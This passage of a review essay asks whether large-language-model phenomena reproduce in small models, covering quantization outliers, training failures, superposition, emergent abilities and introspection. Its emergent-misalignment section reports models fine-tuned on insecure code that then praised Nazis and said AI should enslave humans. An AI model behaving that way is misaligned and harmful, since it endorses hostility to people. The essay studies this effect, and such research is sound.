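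Dettmers and colleagues called the jump a phase shift, but their data make it look less abrupt. When they plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of parameter count, it followed a smooth exponential curve. Small models already had outliers, though only in some layers and for some texts, and the team had set its thresholds so that the 125-million-parameter model would have exactly one. The 6-billion-parameter model just below the jump was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model just above it came from Meta, so the comparison mixes a change of size with a change of training recipe.

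A year later, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested the recipe directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023). They trained 6-billion-parameter models of a single architecture from scratch, changing one or two training choices at a time. Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, cut the performance lost to rounding from 1.36% to 0.09%. Clipping unusually large gradients also reduced the damage from rounding. More dropout, the random switching-off of neurons, increased it, as did fp16, a 16-bit number format with a narrower range than the alternative, bf16. The team then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. Rounding reduced its performance on three standard tests by 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size.

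So large scale is not enough to make a model fragile under rounding. A small model with the same problem would show that large scale is also unnecessary, but the evidence for this is thinner. Ahmadian and colleagues started with 410-million-parameter models but saw hardly any degradation, so they moved up to 6 billion. The performance drops they report at that size are only one or two percent, far smaller than OPT-66B's collapse, so the settings they varied may be only part of the cause. They also found no clear correlation between sensitivity to rounding and the outlier counts that Dettmers and colleagues had used. The smaller runs were more useful for predicting which settings would work at larger scale. The team chose its settings from early checkpoints of 6-billion-parameter runs, and the choice held up at nearly nine times the size. Ahmadian and colleagues did not vary the architecture,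 but *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) did, testing designs meant to reduce outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Recent research concentrates on two related effects. Massive activations are extreme values in a few dimensions of a few tokens, and an attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of the model's attention whatever its meaning. Small models develop massive activations in ordinary training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed a 410-million-parameter model through training, and its largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320. In a version with gated attention, which can turn down the output of the attention step, this average never exceeded 69.4. In a model with about a billion parameters, the largest single value was 17,536 without gating and 378 with it.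 These activations differ somewhat from the outliers reported in 2022, which affected three-quarters of all token positions at 6.7 billion parameters, but they show that activations in the hundreds or thousands also occur in smaller models.

Attention sinks are widespread, but the mechanism that causes them in one architecture may not be the cause in another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the frequent pairing of massive activations and attention sinks to pre-norm, a design choice in which the network rescales its activations before each processing step. When they removed it, the two effects no longer occurred together. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations first appear in one particular layer, so they emerge abruptly with depth inside a model, not with model size. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention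 Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) gives the strongest reason for caution about generalising from a small model. It identifies the components that produce sinks in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but each of these components is absent from other models that still have sinks.

### Training instabilities

Dettmers and colleagues suspected that outliers would also destabilise 16-bit training in large models. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that massive activations absorb the pressure attention sinks put on gradients, which helps keep training stable. Its evidence comes from suppressing massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. Research on outliers has thus begun to overlap with research on failed training runs, but the best small-scale work on failed runs dates from 2023.

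That work is the study by Wortsman and colleagues of small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, at high learning rates. The main failure involves attention. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the attention logit between tokens i and j is

z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The network turns these logits into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e^z. If two tokens have logits that differ by 1, the higher one gets 73% of their combined weight. If the logits differ by 10, it gets 99.995%. Once logits reach the thousands, almost all the weight falls on a single token, and training fails. Both q and k depend on the parameters, so doubling the weights that produce them quadruples the logits, and Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is why the growth runs away. The remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales queries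 and keys to a standard size before the network multiplies them.

The learning rate at which training breaks down falls as models get larger, so a rate that is safe for a small model can be too high for a large one. This is why teams that kept their settings fixed saw the failure only in large models.

A second failure is that the output logits can all drift in the same direction during training. The probability of token i is e^(y_i)/Z, where the y's are the logits and Z is the sum of all the e^(y_j). Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't prevent this drift. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the logits became extremely negative late in training. Google's engineers had seen the problem in PaLM, a large language model, and had added a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss to keep Z near 1. The same penalty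 fixed the problem in the small model.

This work reaches all three grades. The shared remedies are the evidence for a shared mechanism. The team also correctly forecast a failure at a learning rate of 0.01 by fitting a curve to the largest attention logit in each smaller model. Every run with a logit above about 10,000 had diverged, and the curve predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that threshold. The predicted value was also close to that model's actual largest logit. To check the threshold separately, the team forced attention logits of a chosen size into a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than the loss of a model that looks only at the previous token.

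"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" also reports a problem that researchers had barely documented. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of gradient size plus a tiny constant, normally 10^(−8). Gradients shrank as models grew and learning rates rose. Once they were about as small as the constant, the updates became too small to be useful. Lowering the constant to 10^(−15) improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

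This success has limits. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not the sudden loss spikes that also affect large runs. Even with qk-layernorm, larger models remained more sensitive to the learning rate. The forecast extended only to a model with 4.8 billion parameters, which was modest for 2023, when models with 175 billion already existed.

### Superposition and the scaling of loss

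Loss falls as a power law across models of all sizes. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) look for the origin of this trend in superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. A language model may have to represent fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

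They adapt a toy model that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. Each data point is a list x of n features, most of them zero, and feature i is active with probability p_i. The toy compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is much smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is the squared difference between y and x. Row i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The toy model has no attention and does not predict text.

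Without superposition, a toy model of width m represents the m most frequent features, each in its own direction, and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total probability of the ignored features, p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …. If p_i falls off as i^(−α), with α greater than 1, this sum falls roughly as m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.2 the exponent is only 0.2, so doubling the width cuts the loss by 13%. Other frequency patterns may not give a power law.

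Under strong superposition, the toy model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. When only feature j is active, the output for feature i picks up a false signal of size W_i · W_j, which adds (W_i · W_j)² to the loss. The squares of a unit vector's m components add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1 whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly. The exponent rose, to about 2(α − 1), only when the frequencies were very uneven. They inferred that last rule from their experiments and explain its two extremes with rough arguments, but they don't solve the toy model exactly.

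They then turned to four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published measurements of the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the toy's value of 1, although the first falls short by about twice its stated uncertainty.

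This clearly reproduces the effect, and the insensitivity to frequencies resembles universality in physics. The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that the directions for different tokens in real models have mean squared overlaps of roughly 1/m, but random directions would too, so this doesn't distinguish their account from many others. They mention another toy model, with a different mechanism, that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, though they think it applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. Real models also get deeper as they get wider. They assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate, and the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. The decisive experiment would change the amount of superposition in a language model, leave everything else alone, and test whether the loss moves as predicted. Liu and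 colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and they see a hint of this in the good results of an architecture that holds its vectors at a fixed length, though it wasn't designed to test the theory.

The toy model also has a limited range. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to favor adding layers over increasing width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites a follow-up 2026 conference paper on depth by members of the group.

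### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. In February 2025, a group of safety researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers included recommendations of illegal acts, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes a dataset of 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On a selected set of harmless questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

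In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make models broadly misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content.

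"Emergent Misalignment" uses the word "emergent" because it describes unexpected behaviours found only in sufficiently large or capable models, and the paper's results seemed to fit. The misalignment rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. But part of the apparent absence came from the format of the questions. When the models had to answer inside a Python template, which was closer in form to the training data, the share of misaligned answers rose in every model fine-tuned on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

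Turner and colleagues then built small models that show the effect and take little compute to study. They call these model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of code. Betley and colleagues report that this work found the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, with misalignment rates of up to 40%, though the smallest models may not have reached that rate. A model with half a billion parameters is small by current standards, so emergent misalignment does not require a frontier model. Researchers got the effect in small models by changing the training data, much as Wortsman and colleagues reproduced training failures in small models by changing the learning rate.

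It is less certain how well the small versions hold up under closer study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the financial-advice experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one version, they froze the model and trained only a minimal add-on that shifts its activations along a single direction, as Turner and colleagues had done. They alternated between training on harmful and sound advice, and scored 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The misalignment appeared, vanished after only 40 examples of sound advice, and did not return when they went back to harmful advice. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also failed to find the clear spike in gradient size that Turner and colleagues had reported. The earlier work had linked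 the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the add-on's direction, but here that turn appeared only in the first phase of training.

Emergent misalignment has been firmly reproduced in small models, but its mechanism has not. The mechanism's signatures vary between two experiments on similar models, so they are a poor basis for claims about GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a 32-billion-parameter base model, which had never been trained to act as an assistant, so assistant training isn't the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that much of the pattern is already present. Other researchers attribute the effect to persona features, internal patterns that correspond to kinds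 of character. None of these studies used a small model to forecast the rate of misalignment in a larger one, so the case has not yet reached the grade of prediction.

### Self-checking learned by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In early 2025, DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that such training could lead a language model to search for solutions within a single long answer, trying an approach and abandoning it if it failed. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same behavior would develop in two models with only 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

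The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores and went through 250 steps of identical training. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

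Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to four behaviours that they counted in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all of them more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked answers containing these behaviours, and after the same reinforcement learning it matched or outperformed Qwen. Worked answers that reached wrong solutions helped just as much if they contained the behaviours. Filler text of the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30 to 35%. In another experiment, they continued Llama's original training with a further 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviours. This also brought it level with Qwen, while similar text without the behaviours helped little.

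This is unusually good causal evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and ruled out the obvious alternatives. But they ran reinforcement learning only on 3-billion-parameter models. They also measured Llama-3.1-70B without any such training. It showed more of the behaviours than its 3-billion-parameter relative but fewer than the small Qwen, and it still rarely abandoned a failed approach. This suggests that size helps, but that for these behaviours the difference between model families outweighed a factor of more than twenty in size. The researchers did not test the prediction that the 70-billion-parameter model would also improve slowly under reinforcement learning. So the case reaches the grade of effect, with a mechanism established only among small models.

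Llama's success depended partly on material from larger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, wrote the worked answers that helped Llama succeed, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the mathematical text. This doesn't affect the claim about reproduction, which allows any design, and the smaller Qwen model needed no such help in these experiments. But it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a 3-billion-parameter model can acquire the behaviours unaided.

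### Are these cases a fair sample?

Five successes out of five are less impressive than they look, because nobody picked the phenomena at random. A team that reproduces a large-model phenomenon in a small system has a publishable result, while a team that tries and fails usually has only an inconclusive one, since a better design might have worked. Suppose that researchers attempt 50 reproductions and 5 succeed. If all the successes are published but only one in nine of the failures is, the literature will contain 5 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%.

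These numbers are invented, and the real rate is unknown, but the cases show signs of the problem. Ahmadian and colleagues mention in one sentence that 410-million-parameter models showed little sensitivity to rounding, as a reason for moving to larger models. If they had been unable to afford larger models, they might not have published a paper. Wortsman and colleagues left sudden loss spikes out of their study. Researchers also choose which phenomena to try to reproduce, and presumably prefer those that look tractable.

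A researcher who keeps varying the learning rate, dataset and question format until a small model misbehaves may produce a different phenomenon that only looks the same as the large-model one. The best protection against this is evidence about the mechanism. Such evidence exists for the training failures, because the same remedies work in small and large models. The small versions of emergent misalignment have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

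The objection does not weaken any single refutation, but it does mean that the many phenomena reproduced so far are not evidence that a newly reported one will probably be reproducible too. To support that inference, someone would have to fix a list of phenomena first reported in large models before looking for small versions, then count the failures along with the successes.

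## What does it show when a behaviour appears only in large models?

The standard example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI language models of different sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested them with fifty solved sums in the prompt, and accuracy jumped from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to about 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe the graph as a hockey stick. It has no point between these two sizes, which differ thirteenfold, so nobody knows how steep the rise was.

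*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines emergent abilities as those that appear only in models above a certain size. It lists more than twenty, with thresholds from 40 million to 540 billion parameters.

The addition figures are out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no fine-tuning for arithmetic, and they got at least 98.5% of simple additions right. So something besides parameter count held back the smaller versions of GPT-3. The 2022 paper allowed for this, since it treats the threshold as something that better data could lower. The prompt also affects accuracy. The largest version of GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit sums right with no solved examples and 66% with one.

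A behaviour can be missing from small models for at least four reasons. The scoring may hide gradual progress, or the small models may have come from unlucky training runs. They may also have had too little of some resource, such as data or training, or they may lack an ingredient that no amount of ordinary training would give them.

### Scoring

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. A model with p = 0.80 scores 11%, one with p = 0.95 scores 60%, and one with p = 0.99 scores 90%.

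A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. If a model gives each correct token probability p, its loss per token is L = −ln p, and its chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right is e^(−10L). As the loss halves from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, that chance rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Under a power law, each halving takes the same multiplicative increase in scale, but the first would be invisible on a graph of accuracy.

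In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps arise in this way and called emergent abilities a mirage. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves after replotting the results with continuous measures, but accepted that some jumps might be real. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported supporting evidence from arithmetic, where the loss on the correct answer falls smoothly as models grow.

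But exact scoring can't fully explain GPT-3's addition results. The 13-billion-parameter version got 55.5% of two-digit sums right. The answer to a two-digit sum has at least two digits, and the answer to a three-digit sum has at most four. If every digit were equally likely to be right, independently of the others, accuracy on three-digit sums should have been at least 0.555², or 31%. It was 8.4%, so individual digits must have been harder to get right in longer sums.

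Other replies to Schaeffer and colleagues concern tasks with short answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice tests. It replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model assigns to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Both still improved abruptly once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures while a small transformer trains, so continuous measures can change suddenly even in a small model.

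A measure may also be smooth because it measures something other than the ability in question. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined token edit distance, the number of tokens separating an answer from the correct one, on a word-unscrambling task. This distance was a poor guide to whether the answer was right and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

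Even the loss on the correct answer has this problem. The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998, so a model that has learned only this range, and guesses within it, gives the right answer a probability of about one in 1,800. Its loss is much lower than that of a model that does not reply with a number, but neither can add. "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reports a similar result for GPT-3 models asked to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss improved smoothly with model size, but tiny models gave no significant probability to the right names, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right.

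The scoring explanation is at least easy to check, because researchers can rescore small models they already have. If a continuous score improves with size among these models, something relevant is developing before accuracy starts to rise. To conclude that the small models partly have the ability itself, researchers also have to rule out that the models have only learned what an answer looks like.

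### Chance

Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so their results can't separate an effect of size from an effect of the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints about digit positions, which makes the task easier. At many model sizes the results split into two clusters, with some runs succeeding on the longer sums and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

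An invented example shows how one run per size can mislead. Suppose the chance that a trained model succeeds is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A team that trains one model at each size has about a 74% chance of seeing a clean jump, where every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. A second team could easily see the jump at a different size.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring did not cause them. Chance did not explain every failure either. Models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. When the team varied depth, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.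 A study with one run per size would therefore have overestimated the minimum size needed.

To limit the computation needed to test language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the data, some of the smaller models scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around that level or above. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the 80 versions shared most of their parameters, and the low and high scorers differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format.

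*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used complete training runs instead, with ten different initialisations at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. It found that abilities also appear abruptly and at random during training, when a model learns the attention patterns required for a task.

One small model that lacks a behaviour is poor evidence that small models can't have it. If the behaviour appears in 10% of training runs, there is a 35% chance that it will be absent from all of ten independent runs. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

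### Resource thresholds

If small models fail with every seed, they may not have enough of something that larger models have. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests depth as one possibility, since a task with many sequential steps may need a similar number of layers. "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" points to the training loss instead, and "Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?" quotes its proposal to redefine an emergent ability as one that models have at lower loss but not at higher loss. Under this definition, a newer model can be smaller than GPT-3 and still be better at addition, because better training can bring it to a lower loss. But a loss threshold only marks when an ability appears and doesn't identify what the model has learned by then.

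Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to identify what causes sudden improvements by studying a toy model. They invented a language with English parts of speech, a grammar, and rules about which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a transformer on fresh sentences from the language to produce valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words. Performance on the narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once the model had learned the grammar and the rules about words.

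Lubana and colleagues compare this with percolation, the sudden appearance of a connected path when someone adds links to a network at random. Imagine a dot for each of E entities, such as "man", and each of K properties, such as "walk", with M links between entities and properties that belong together. In the standard theory of random graphs, following links from an entity leads to about M/E properties, and each of these leads to about M/K further entities. The chain keeps growing if

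(M/E) · (M/K) > 1, which means M > √(E·K).

In the team's default setup, the language has ten separate classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The threshold for a large cluster to form in such a class would be about 400 links. With 200 links, the clusters stay small, but with 800, one large cluster connects much of the class. The large cluster appears abruptly even though links accumulate steadily. If a model could use these connections to infer pairings it had never seen, its performance would also jump.

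Their percolation model predicted how the point of onset would shift when they changed the structure of the data, so it is more than an analogy drawn after the fact. Their definition of emergence is also stricter than the one from 2022, because it requires several tasks to improve together and the improvement to coincide with learning some regularity in the data. However, they varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model, so the experiment shows how gradually adding data can produce a sudden ability, but not that adding parameters has the same effect.

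### Missing ingredients

When a behaviour appears only in large models, small models may have too little of some resource, in which case they would acquire the behaviour if they had more of that resource. The remaining possibility is that they lack something different in kind, such as a type of data, a stage of training or a part of the architecture.

A model that fails a task only because it is too small can appear to need a different design. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected either its architecture, which reads text in one direction, or its training objective, and suggested building a model that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

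People also sometimes wrongly conclude that an effect needs a large model. One team found that fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports both cases.

Some ingredients may be impossible to separate from size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. A proven size requirement like this limits what any small model could do, while the other examples show only what small models have done so far.

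### Following reversed labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported a behaviour that seemed to need scale. The researchers gave models prompts containing examples with the wrong labels, such as favourable reviews marked "negative", then had them label new examples and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the labels in the prompt and relied on its training would score well. A model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score 0%, and one that guessed between two labels would score 50%.

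Larger models could score well below guessing, which means they were following the reversed labels. Small models relied more on prior knowledge. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, even when every example in the prompt had the wrong label.

The GPT-3 result suggests that scoring is part of the explanation, since those models responded to the reversed labels without fully adopting them. Accuracy can completely hide a weaker response. If reversed labels cut a model's probability for the true label from 0.9 to 0.55, its most likely answer and its score stay the same. Separating the effect of size from chance would take several training runs at each size.

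Training also strongly affects the behaviour. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning had weakened models' ability to follow reversed labels. Symbol tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, improved this ability at every size tested, although the training data contained no reversed labels. On some datasets, the symbol-tuned models followed reversed labels much more accurately than they would have by guessing. This suggests that developers can strengthen the behaviour in small models through training, which undermines the idea that size alone accounts for it.

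More recent evidence from small models is limited. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that small models gave the reversed label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override" rate of exactly zero, but this isn't evidence about small models, because the measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels.

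### Introspective awareness

A more recent candidate comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first circulated in 2025) tested whether models can report on their own activations. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then used a different prompt to tell the model that researchers might inject thoughts and ask whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

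An answer counted as a success if it reported an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. The third condition matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from having mentioned the concept. Lindsey tested nine production versions of Claude on 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether injections just made Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, he repeated them with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it did not answer yes more often.

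These results do not show that introspective awareness is confined to large models. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, and apart from the top two models, performance was not closely related to capability. Lindsey's other tests support this conclusion. In one, models had to copy out a sentence while naming a thought injected over it, and all of them did much better than chance. In another, he told models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, and their activations represented the word regardless of how capable they were.

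Several teams have since looked for the effect in open models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that Vogel replicated it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with suitable prompting. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also replicated it in a Qwen model of that size, and found that the model usually denied an injection in its sampled answers even when its output probabilities showed a trace of one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning can raise detection to 95.5% with no false positives. The tuned model correctly identified 71.2% of concepts, including concepts absent from the fine-tuning data.

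It is less clear what these models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model and found no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". Lindsey had found "apple" was also one of the most common false reports from a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests that a model may be sensitive to an irregularity in its processing without representing its own state as such. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate such a representation.

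In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) studied the smallest models in this line of work. They first showed that Lindsey's question does not work for every model. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an injection made "yes" more likely by almost the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about humans breathing underwater. They therefore injected a pattern into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one, so that a general bias towards "yes" could not help it answer correctly.

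At the best layer and strength, the Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked the right sentence out of five about 65% of the time and the 8-billion version about 88%, while the 1-billion version did no better than chance. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, and the averages are much lower. With ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the 3-billion model averaged 14.4% and the 8-billion model 16.8%.

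Hahami and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on this task, raising its average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training with random noise in place of concept patterns reached only 14.9%, so practice with the question format alone was not enough. The same method raised the larger models to only 34.7% and 28.3%, reversing the original ranking by size. They also report that the smallest model got better at judging which of two injections was stronger, without any training on that task. But its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2% at best, and chance was 50%, so this is weak evidence for a general ability. "Can LLMs Introspect?" points out that such fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing an existing capacity.

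All four explanations could contribute to the apparent advantage of large models. Lindsey's four conditions work much like the ten-token answer, since an answer has to meet all of them at once. If each held independently two-thirds of the time, the success rate would be 20%. The scoring explanation also predicts the hidden signal in the Qwen model's probabilities. Chance is harder to assess, because nobody has several independently trained copies of Opus 4.1. The difference between the untrained 1-billion and 3-billion Llama models fits a resource threshold. But Lindsey found that models without post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no net success. This makes post-training, which small models can also receive, the best candidate for a missing ingredient.

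### Separating a missing ingredient from the rest

To test for a missing ingredient, researchers have to name it in advance. Suppose they suspect a certain kind of post-training. They would train small models with many seeds, giving half the models that post-training and keeping everything else the same. They would measure the behaviour with a continuous score as well as the original one, and compare models at equal loss. The expected results would then differ depending on which explanation is correct.

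| Explanation | Small models without the ingredient |
|---|---|
| Scoring | A continuous score for the behaviour already improves with size |
| Chance | Some seeds succeed and others fail |
| Resource threshold | They succeed once they match the loss or component skills of a successful large model |
| Missing ingredient | Every seed fails, even at matched loss, but adding the ingredient produces the behaviour |

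Matching the loss is difficult because small models may never reach a large model's final loss. Researchers can instead use an early checkpoint of the large model, saved when its loss equalled the small models' final loss. If the checkpoint shows the behaviour and the small models don't, overall loss cannot explain the difference. If adding an ingredient to small models produces the behaviour, researchers should also remove that ingredient from the large model and check that the behaviour disappears, because the small models may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

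Gandhi and colleagues came close to this design when they gave a small Llama model worked answers containing self-checking and compared them with filler text of the same length, but they did not remove the ingredient from a large model. Hahami and colleagues usefully included random noise as a control, but they started from one pretrained model of each size, so they can't say whether another 1-billion-parameter model would have succeeded without fine-tuning.

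Adding the suspected ingredient to a small model cannot be done in full if that ingredient is size itself, or something that only size provides. If small models failed to show the behaviour at every random seed, even when their loss matched that of the large models, it would be more plausible that the behaviour depends on size, but this would not prove it.

### What a failed search supports

Failed searches are evidence for the appearance reading because it concerns small models trained in the ordinary way, which researchers can sample. If 29 such models trained with different seeds all fail, researchers can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of such models succeed. This conclusion holds only for the training recipe, prompts and scoring they used. For example, "Models with 13 billion parameters can't reliably add three-digit numbers" was a reasonable summary of GPT-3 but would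 be false today.

The reproduction reading covers every small system that anyone could design, and no experiment can sample that population. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models failed at three-digit sums, but small transformers that Zhao and colleagues built for addition could handle 40 digits, given the right training data, reversed answers and position hints. This shows that addition doesn't require a large network, although these transformers can do almost nothing else and don't explain why GPT-3 improved when it did.

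## Do networks become easier to describe as they grow?

Systems can also become easier to describe as they grow. Magnets are one example, and a model of memory is one of the oldest examples in neural networks.

### A memory with a sharp limit

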